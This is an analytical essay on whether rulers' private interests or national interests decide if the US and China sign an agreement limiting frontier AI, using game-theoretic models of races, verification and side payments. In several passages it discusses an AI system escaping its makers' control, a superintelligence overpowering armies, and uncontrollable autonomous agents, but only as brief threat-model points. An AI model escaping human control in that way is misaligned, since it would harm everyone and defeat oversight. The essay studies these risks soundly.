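# Ruling elites, national interests and an international AI agreement

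## What it means for rulers and nations to want different things from an AI agreement

An AI agreement is a binding deal between states that limits the development or use of the most advanced AI systems. Whether governments make one depends partly on who gains and who loses inside each country, because a treaty affects the people who sign it differently from the people they govern.

Suppose two rival countries are racing to build more capable AI, and each faces a 20 per cent chance that the race ends in a catastrophe. An agreement would cut that chance to 5 per cent. If a country would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, the agreement reduces its expected loss by 15 points. The agreement also slows economic growth, a loss of 5 points, so the country comes out 10 points ahead. But the largest AI companies fund the leader's party, and the security services use the newest models to watch the opposition.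 Signing would anger the companies and let foreign inspectors into the data centres on which the security services rely. Suppose the leader counts the country's 10 points in full, but puts the private loss of money, support and control at 12. Signing would leave the leader 2 points worse off, so the leader refuses and the country forgoes its 10 points.

### What an agreement would limit, and how anyone would check

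Most proposals would regulate training, the stage at which a developer builds a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023. Most would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some proposals add stricter tiers, such as Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The paper favours a single threshold above which auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management, and an international network of government safety institutes could pause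 the work.

Computation appeals to treaty drafters because it depends on physical chips. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can count them. But computation is a rough measure of danger, because better algorithms get the same ability out of less of it. The parties would therefore have to keep revising the threshold. One proposal has them meet at least once a year to do this, and some researchers would revise it every couple of months. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation would not halt progress altogether, since better data and algorithms would still improve models below the cap.

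An agreement could also restrict military uses, for instance by requiring a human to approve every major strike. Such a rule is easier to announce than a cap on training but probably much harder to check, because the same weapon can run with or without a human in charge. An inspector who examines it in peacetime learns little about how a commander will use it in a war.

Verification, the inspections and monitoring by which parties check each other's compliance, would be demanding for both sides. To trust a cap on training, each would need to know where the other keeps its large clusters of chips, and enough about the work running on them to rule out a secret training run. Testing the finished models could not replace these checks. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI safety institute as saying that tests cannot at present certify a system as safe. The parties would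 also have little time. Finke cites a frontier data centre built in around four months, and on that basis recommends that a state wishing to leave an agreement give four months' notice.

Some researchers imagine enforcing an agreement with hardware that would let each party halt AI development on the other's territory by withholding a digital key. Finke assumes that no such hardware exists, in which case a great power's main reason to comply is that a violation would damage its reputation. States have accepted intrusive checks before, when they admitted international inspectors under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke attributes this to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. It is much less clear whether today's leaders hold a similar belief about AI.

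### Where the United States and China stand in early December 2026

The two countries have not agreed to any binding limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). They have a forum for talks, an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and an unpublished understanding about military AI.

The talks grew out of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said in September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 25 September, the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing confirmed the next day as an "AI Dialogue". (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to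 mean AI in general, while researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks.) The passages that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two official texts agree closely. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents, but neither mentions any limits.

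On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to swap methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told journalists the same day that technical discussions had taken place, but said "we don't have anything to announce". Officials set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網).

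Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The specific wording comes from the American side. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US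 relations* (2026) reported a broader remark from Xi, that AI must always remain under human control.

The competition goes on in the meantime. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Whose interest is the national interest?

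Asked about the talks, Rubio said that China was "always going to act in the best interest of the Chinese system" and that the United States would do likewise for itself, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. His remarks treat each country as what political scientists call a unitary actor, a state modelled as one decision-maker with one set of preferences. Finke suggests the same simplification for designing an agreement. He would treat the most important nations as rational actors, give them beliefs about AI's risks and benefits, and work out what terms they would prefer. The approach is attractive because it reduces a problem involving more than a billion people to two players and a few numbers.

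Rubio's phrase also shows what the simplification can hide, because the best interest of "the Chinese system" might mean the welfare of everyone in China or the survival of Communist Party rule. From here on, the national interest means an agreement's net benefit to a country's whole population. The ruling elite means the leader and the small group whose support or consent the leader needs to make decisions and stay in office. That group may include party bosses and generals in one country, and legislators and major donors in another.

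The national interest is itself in dispute, and people with different views on AI could all claim to speak for the nation. Citizens want different things from AI, and adding up their gains and losses can produce a total that most of them would reject. In the United States, midterm voters from both parties showed opposition to unrestricted building of data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development. Trump has said he is open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times story (Frudd, 2026).

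Future citizens have no vote, though they would lose everything in a catastrophe that ended their country. How much weight they get can decide whether the agreement benefits the nation. In the invented case, the loss from a catastrophe was 100 points. Somebody who looks only a few years ahead might put it at 30. Cutting the risk by 15 percentage points would then save 4.5 points, less than the 5 points of growth lost under the agreement, so the nation would be worse off. The agreement breaks even when the loss is about 33 points. Somebody who counts every later generation would put the loss far above 100. A refusal therefore does not by itself prove that a leader is selfish, because the leader may have honestly weighed the nation's interests over a shorter period than the critics use.

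### How the interests of rulers and nations come apart

A country and its rulers stand to gain different things from winning an AI race. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said after Shenzhen. A winning country might gain wealth and security, spread over its whole population. Its rulers might also gain prestige, control of the most valuable companies and surveillance tools that make them hard to remove. Rulers can also gain less than their country does, since an elected leader may have left office long before the benefits arrive.

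Defeat and disaster also affect rulers and citizens differently. A ruler whose country loses to a rival may lose office, liberty or life, while most citizens carry on under a weaker government or a new one. A catastrophe that killed everyone would affect both equally, but people with guards and shelters might survive a lesser one. An AI system beyond human control would also threaten rulers' command of the state, which most citizens never had. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent has named uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible subject for the dialogue with China, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Governments have their own reasons to fear both, whatever they think of the danger to the public.

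Lastly, the agreement can hurt the elite more than the nation, as it does in the invented case, where they lose 12 points, or it can benefit them. The wider US–China relationship offers hints of such benefits. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who thought that a farm-trade deal could help Trump at home after his party's midterm losses. Xi has an incentive to keep relations stable before a leadership congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Neither example concerns limits on AI, but a summit on AI could bring the same rewards. Imagine an agreement that nobody can verify and that leaves the risk at 20 per cent. The country loses 5 points of growth and gains nothing in return. A leader who shares that loss but gains 8 points of prestige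 from the ceremony is still 3 points better off, and so has a reason to sign.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

The value of limiting AI at home also depends on what the rival country does, a problem that game theorists describe with two simple games. The table gives the points that one country receives for each pair of choices. It receives zero if both countries race and the 10 points of the earlier case if both keep to the limits. The other figures are again invented.

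| This country's choice | Rival limits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10 | −6 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 14 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 6 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays better whatever the rival does. A side that races gets 14 points instead of 10 if the rival limits AI development, and 0 instead of −6 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 0 points, although each would have got 10 if both had limited development.

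The trust dilemma is also known as the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all hold their places, while each is tempted to run after a passing hare. In this game, each country does best by matching its rival. If the rival keeps to the limits, doing the same yields a payoff of 10, while racing yields 6, so a country has reason to race only if it fears that the rival will. With these payoffs, a country should keep to the limits if it is at least 60 per cent sure that the other will.

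The games differ only in the value of racing alone, which depends largely on how dangerous the winner's own AI would be to the winner. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", which suggests he sees a large gain from winning and so faces a prisoner's dilemma. Finke assumes that the important risks fall on all of humanity, including the states that build the systems. Anyone who believes that strongly enough is in a trust dilemma. A lead also matters, and Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the two countries may not be playing the same game.

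Verification gives each side in a trust dilemma the confidence it lacks that the other will comply, and it can reduce the expected reward for cheating in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival would respond to a detected violation by racing too, both sides would return to zero. Cheating would then be worth less on average than the 10 points for honesty as long as the chance of detection was above about 29 per cent.

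None of this is enough to secure an agreement if the leader would personally lose too much by signing. If we subtract the invented leader's 12-point loss for signing from the payoffs in the table, mutual limits are worth −2 to the leader, which is worse than mutual racing. Game theorists call this deadlock. Even perfect inspections would not change the leader's decision, because distrust of the rival is not what prevents the leader from signing.

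### Four views of what decides the matter

One view is that leaders act more or less in the national interest and will sign an agreement when the payoffs between states favour it. Another is that rulers refuse agreements that would benefit their countries because they personally gain more from the AI race, or from being free to continue it. A third view, opposed to the second, is that rulers have private reasons to sign, since defeat or the loss of control over AI would threaten them more than most citizens. Finally, a leader may be willing to sign and still fail because companies, legislators, generals or officials at home can block the agreement.

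Commentators often combine these views. A comment published by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, calls binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" at present. It attributes this to distrust between rival states, which belongs to the first view, but it also predicts that a serious AI crisis would "weaken vetoes", which makes sense only if somebody holds a veto.

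## The case that national interest decides: models with one player per state

Several recent models of an AI race treat each state as a unitary actor, and the best argument for doing so is based on the size of the stakes. Rulers would die with everyone else in the worst catastrophe, and defeat by a rival could cost them their power. The argument works even if leaders are selfish, as long as their private gains and losses are small compared with losses that nobody in the country could escape. A governing party may fear losing its largest donors, for example, but it would lose them in a catastrophe too.

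If national interest decides what states do, the payoffs to the country as a whole will nearly always predict what its leader does. Adding ministers, companies and generals could make a model worse, because each would need its own payoffs and nobody has measured them. A simple model is also easier to test, because anybody can change one number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### Why a race to superintelligence might be a trust dilemma

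In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking on most tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing beyond AGI to superintelligence. They accept two assumptions that supporters of a race need. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to stop even a nuclear power from retaliating. The other is that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both hold, a race is extremely dangerous for the states in it.

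If China expects an American superintelligence to disarm it, China has a reason to attack American data centres or chip plants before the project succeeds, perhaps by cyberattack, if it thinks it can keep the war limited. The United States could escape this danger if China did not see the threat coming, but that contradicts the assumption that states understand the stakes. Keeping the project secret would be very hard at the necessary scale. China might also hold off because it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be close and the United States might lose.

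Winning would also be dangerous, because a system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that only extremely fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, since rivals would otherwise keep up, and that control is hardest to maintain when progress is fast. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and American democracy might not survive that.

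Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma. In illustrative payoffs that fit their description, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the trust dilemma described earlier. The worse the race is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence each side needs, which is why they think that quite imperfect verification could be enough.

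In these models, danger alone may not be enough to stop a race. In one example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and that this would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival will then build the system. An agreement would have to lower the 20 per cent chance that China builds one.

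This argument depends mainly on the assumption that AI would give a decisive military advantage. If AI instead strengthened armies gradually, rivals would have less reason to launch a preventive attack, and an escaped system would be less able to defeat its makers. The end of American democracy also counts as a loss to the United States in this argument, as it must in any model with one player per state, but the people who would end up in charge might not see it as a loss.

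### When a country that expects to win would still sign

A country with a large lead has the most to give up by signing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine its decision as part of a study of chips with a built-in processor that could prove how their owner had used them. They set the value of an agreement that both sides keep at 1. Winning the race is worth U(W), while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A country that breaks the agreement therefore expects

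U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D),

where P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and P(W | D) is the chance that the country wins after being the first to defect. The agreement is stable as long as this product is below 1.

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie value winning at 1.5 and put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent. The 1.5 is a compromise between states that value additional territory and resources as much as what they already have, which might put victory at between 2 and 10, and states content with their present position, which would put it close to 1. The 10 per cent is roughly in line with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because the survey did not ask about a world without coordination. With these numbers,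 a country gains by cheating only if cheating would give it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If inspectors detect violations quickly, the chance should stay much closer to 50 per cent.

The decision to join works the same way, except that one country may already be well ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. Their main example does not quite support this, because the race would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to such a leader, slightly more than the agreement. The leader would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39. The country behind could also make signing worth more than 1.08 by offering a side payment, a benefit given in return for accepting the agreement.

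The result depends heavily on how much a state values victory. At a value of 2, with the risk still at 10 per cent, a state would need only a 56 per cent chance of winning to make cheating worthwhile. Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it should. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, so a more realistic value for defeat would make racing more attractive.

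Their formula also implies that a high enough risk of catastrophe deters even a country certain to win. When winning is worth 1.5, the risk must exceed one third. (The report gives the threshold as 1/U(W), but its inequality yields 1 − 1/U(W).) Aarne and Petrie call this implication unrealistic, because a country so far ahead could give up part of its lead to develop AI more carefully.

### Why both countries might accelerate anyway

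Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, reach a less hopeful result in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added danger of a catastrophe.

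A country's temptation to accelerate is the improvement in its chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first, or (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which both stay at the baseline and one in which both accelerate.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and the slower country has a 20 per cent chance of being first. The temptation is then 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. With a danger cost of 1, accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's payoff from 7 to 7.8, so neither stays cautious. With a cost of 3, accelerating lowers it from 7 to 5.8, and both can safely stay at the baseline. But if the rival has already accelerated, the country gets 4 by following and only 2.2 by holding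 back, because it bears the danger cost of 3 either way and holding back only reduces its chance of being first.

The result therefore rests on the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among those that future work could relax. If the danger subtracted 3 from payoffs when one country accelerated but 6 when both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 1 by following and 2.2 by holding back. It would hold back, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. Whether a second accelerating country adds much danger is partly an empirical question. It probably adds some if the main fear is a war between the two, or if each project is a separate chance for an AI system to escape control.

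In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can punish the other for accelerating by accelerating in all later rounds. This threat can keep both countries cautious if steady progress at the baseline pace leaves them better off than mutual acceleration and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. The threat weakens as AGI's arrival becomes more likely, because AGI ends the game and leaves fewer rounds for punishment. Two governments that expected AGI within a year would find it much harder to cooperate this way than two that expected it in twenty years.

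### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

In all these models, better monitoring makes cooperation easier. But if monitoring could solve the problem, states should have agreed to limit weapons far more often than they have. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) begins with this puzzle. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often have kept the same balance of power while spending less. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they failed to agree, since a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in.

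In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period the watching state can offer a settlement or take costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. Arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ. Successful arming becomes obvious at once. A deal can deter cheating when

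δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the surplus the two states create by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next period. The left side is the benefit the cheater would lose, multiplied by the chance of exposure. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain, minus the cost of trying. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet.

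Sometimes satellites and spies provide enough monitoring without the other side's cooperation. When they don't, the other side has to admit inspectors, who may learn more than whether it is complying. A visit to a missile factory can reveal how good the permitted missiles are or where to bomb the building. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the watching state, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting the weapon, and the inspections would never have to be perfect.

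A state may therefore refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide about its compliance. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that, without a deal, a state keeps inspectors out to protect its position in a war, even when everyone knows that it is arming.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest example of a misunderstood refusal. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm this from outside, because Iraq had hidden such programmes successfully before. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspectors there would also have learned how he protected himself. The security office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was helping opponents who were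 trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction of inspections as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

The Iraqi case fits the trade-off better than it fits the assumption that a state is a unitary actor. The inspections mainly threatened Saddam and his regime, while ordinary Iraqis might well have been better off with inspectors everywhere than with sanctions and war. In discussing the case, Coe and Vaynman replace the security of the state, which their model uses, with the ruler's survival.

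The negotiations between the world wars come closer to a conflict between national interests. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see one under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, since conscripts could become soldiers and civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers. Allied supervision of Germany after 1918 had shown that such inspections could work, but Britain still resisted them. The Admiralty feared they would expose how far its stocks of war material had run down, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. American officials feared Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

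During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could observe for itself. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded once satellites had improved. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to watch because their launchers were mobile. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later settled on access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The resulting treaty eliminated all land-based intermediate-range missiles held by the two countries.

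The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending a milder trade-off would have saved. Coe and Vaynman recognise that domestic opponents have fought arms control. In their view, opponents succeed because the rival state will not accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks. This is a fair account of hawks who sincerely fear cheating, but it does not cover people who would lose money or influence under a treaty however well it was verified.

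An agreement covering all AI would face a severe trade-off, because civilian and military systems look alike and run throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman expect a milder trade-off for an agreement covering only superintelligence. A superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and a government could train its models in separate buildings from its military AI. They accept that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or train with much less computing power. The chips that Aarne and Petrie study might ease the problem, because they could report on compliance without opening the whole building to inspection. But each side would have to trust the chip, and Aarne and Petrie expect that a sufficiently suspicious state might insist on a new, jointly developed design for fear of hidden weaknesses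 in an existing one.

### How growing computing power can undermine a pause

An agreement that works when countries sign it may stop working later, even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, close to the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes. Both stop improving their most capable AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits two years, the gap in ability is the same, but it has far more computing power and needs only 5.7 months, so the leader has less time to discover the violation and respond.

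In Gan's example, honest cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the cheater, but timely discovery returns both countries to an open race worth 1 to each. The cheater therefore risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. Maintaining that chance costs more as the time available to detect cheating shrinks. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains from cooperation over an open race.

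| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never begin cooperating. A verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research would make cooperation safer and extend it to 25.5 months. Closer rivals have less time to cooperate. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up 4.4 months from the start, too quickly for an agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

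One of Gan's variations shows that the danger that makes both sides want a pause can also weaken the threat that enforces it. In this variation, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so a leader who discovers cheating would rather stay paused than rejoin the race. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it from cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.

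Gan presents the dates as illustrations and says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control. The model also treats the point at which a follower overtakes a paused leader as decisive, but in the same calibration a leader that restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat. On the other hand, Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the risk that inspectors learn military secrets. Including that risk, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory, would probably shorten the agreement.

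### The nation's decision in numbers

The earlier case of two rivals left out the possibility of winning or losing the race. A fuller version, still with illustrative numbers, sets the value of the agreement to the nation at 1, after allowing for slower growth and for any danger that remains. A race carries the same 20 per cent risk of catastrophe as before, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the country avoids one, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, worth 1.5, and a 40 per cent chance of losing. Losing is worth 0.3, because most people would survive a defeat. The value of racing is therefore

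0.8 × (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.12) = 0.816.

This is less than 1, so the nation signs. Its rival, with a 40 per cent chance of winning and the same values, would get 0.624 from racing, so it also signs.

Without any risk of catastrophe, the race would be worth 1.02 to the nation, barely more than the agreement, so any risk above about 2 per cent makes signing the better choice. This threshold is low because the other numbers leave the two options almost equal, and it would rise quickly if they changed. If winning were worth 2, the race would be worth 1.056 even with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the nation would refuse to sign. At the same risk, it would also refuse, though only just, if winning were worth 1.5 and it had an 80 per cent chance of winning. The race would then be worth 1.008, and the nation would sign only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 21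 per cent.

The calculation also applies after signing, if both countries would resume the race once a violation was discovered. A nation with a 60 per cent chance of winning has no reason to restart the race openly. It would have a reason to cheat if a secret project could raise that chance above about 79 per cent before inspectors found it.

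## The case that rulers gain by refusing

The nation in the invented case signs the agreement because racing is worth only 0.816 to it, compared with 1 for the agreement. Suppose its ruler accepts every number in that calculation except the value of victory, which the nation puts at 1.5. The ruler also expects private gains from winning, and so counts victory 1.5 times as highly, at 2.25. Racing is then worth

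0.8 × (0.6 × 2.25 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8 × (1.35 + 0.12) = 1.176

to the ruler, who refuses. Any multiple above about 1.26 would have the same effect. The size of the prize matters less to a ruler who is unlikely to win it. If the rival's ruler had the same multiple of 1.5 but only a 40 per cent chance of winning, racing would be worth 0.864, and that ruler would still sign.

Outsiders cannot easily measure how much more a ruler values victory than the country does, because a ruler who values it one third more will make the same choice as a ruler who faithfully represents a country that values victory at 2.

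### How Jackson and Morelli define political bias

The best-known model of this gap between leader and country concerns war. War destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided, so there should be a bargain that both prefer to fighting. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) explains why leaders may reject such bargains even when both sides know the odds of winning.

Jackson and Morelli reduce each country's politics to one pivotal decision-maker, such as a monarch, a president or the median voter. This person's political bias is their share of the gains from war divided by their share of what the country has at risk. A general who would control 10 per cent of the spoils, but has 5 per cent of the national wealth to lose, has a bias of 2. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains against losses as the country does. Jackson and Morelli also count gains other than money, such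 as glory, power for the army, business for a leader's friends, or a better chance of re-election in wartime. Bias can also be below 1, for example if an elected leader would lose office after a defeat.

In the model, war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's. A leader with bias B and a chance p of winning wants war if

B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × (own wealth).

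Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war between them. War destroys 10 per cent of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 per cent of the loser's. Each country can then expect to gain 20 from winning and lose 30, of which 10 is destruction and 20 is the risk of having to hand over wealth to the victor. An unbiased leader therefore stays at peace, while a leader attacks if their bias exceeds 1.5, which is the expected loss of 30 divided by the expected gain of 20.

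### When a payment can prevent a conflict

Even an unbiased leader may want war if the country is poor and its neighbour is rich. Suppose the first country has wealth of only 50 and everything else stays the same. It now expects to gain 20 and lose 15, so war is worth 5 to it. The richer country expects to lose 30 and gain 10, so war would cost it 20. Any payment between 5 and 20 from the richer country to the poorer one leaves both better off than fighting. The difference between 5 and 20 is the wealth the war would destroy. Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased countries can always find such a payment, provided that the recipient can commit to peace after taking the money.

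A leader's bias can make the payment needed to prevent war larger than the other leader will pay. In an example where both countries again have wealth of 100, an unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid war, and a rival with a bias of 3 will accept 10 but no less. A rival with a bias of 4 would demand 12.5, so the countries fight. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both prefer war to peace and neither has reason to pay.

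A payment can also fail because it makes the recipient stronger. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a transfer of 10 raises the recipient's chance of victory from 50 to 75 per cent, and its leader, who has made no binding promise of peace, attacks anyway. A transfer of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace. Payments made directly to a foreign leader do more to prevent war than payments to the country, because the leader keeps more of the money, but they still cannot satisfy every leader.

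A biased leader can benefit the country. When a leader with a bias of 3 faces an unbiased one, the biased leader's country receives 10 and nobody fights, so its citizens do better than they would have done under a leader who shared their views. Jackson and Morelli find that at least one of two countries will therefore choose a biased leader if it can. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* later extended the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In that version, a country able to select its leader always selects one biased towards war. A leader who refuses an AI agreement is therefore not necessarily betraying the nation. An early refusal might be a way to get better terms, and voters might have chosen the leader for that purpose. The tactic is risky, because a country that misjudges its rival's strength or resolve can end up in a conflict instead of getting better terms.

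### What carries over from war to an AI race

A race, like a war, can leave two countries with less to divide. In the running case, racing is worth 1.44 to the two countries together, while the agreement is worth 2. The rival's share of that gain is 0.376. The biased ruler, who gets 1.176 from racing, needs a little more than 0.176 extra to sign, so the rival could offer a side payment of that size and still gain from the agreement. This assumes that the ruler values the payment at the same rate as the country does. Once the ruler's multiple rises above about 1.78, the necessary payment exceeds the rival's entire gain, and no deal is possible.

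The danger that an inducement will strengthen its recipient also applies to AI, and may be worse there. A country with better technology would naturally offer advanced chips or access to its models in return for a signature. Either would put the recipient in a stronger position if the agreement collapsed. Food, market access or the removal of tariffs would be safer, though the people who run an AI programme might value them less.

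In Jackson and Morelli's model of war, a defeated country usually has some wealth left and its leader keeps a share, but human extinction would leave even a biased ruler with nothing. A high enough risk will therefore persuade such a ruler to sign. In the running case, the ruler who values victory at 2.25 refuses to sign until the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 32 per cent, while the threshold for the nation is about 2 per cent.

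Jackson and Morelli also assume that both countries know the chance of victory. Nobody knows the chance of winning an AI race, or the chance of a catastrophe. A ruler may therefore refuse an agreement out of sincere optimism, which foreign governments may mistake for bias. A side payment might win over a biased ruler, but an optimistic one may need better evidence.

### Why a small group of supporters can prefer the race

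Selectorate theory offers one explanation for a leader's bias. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, define the selectorate as the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In their theory, leaders with larger winning coalitions put more emphasis on effective public policy.

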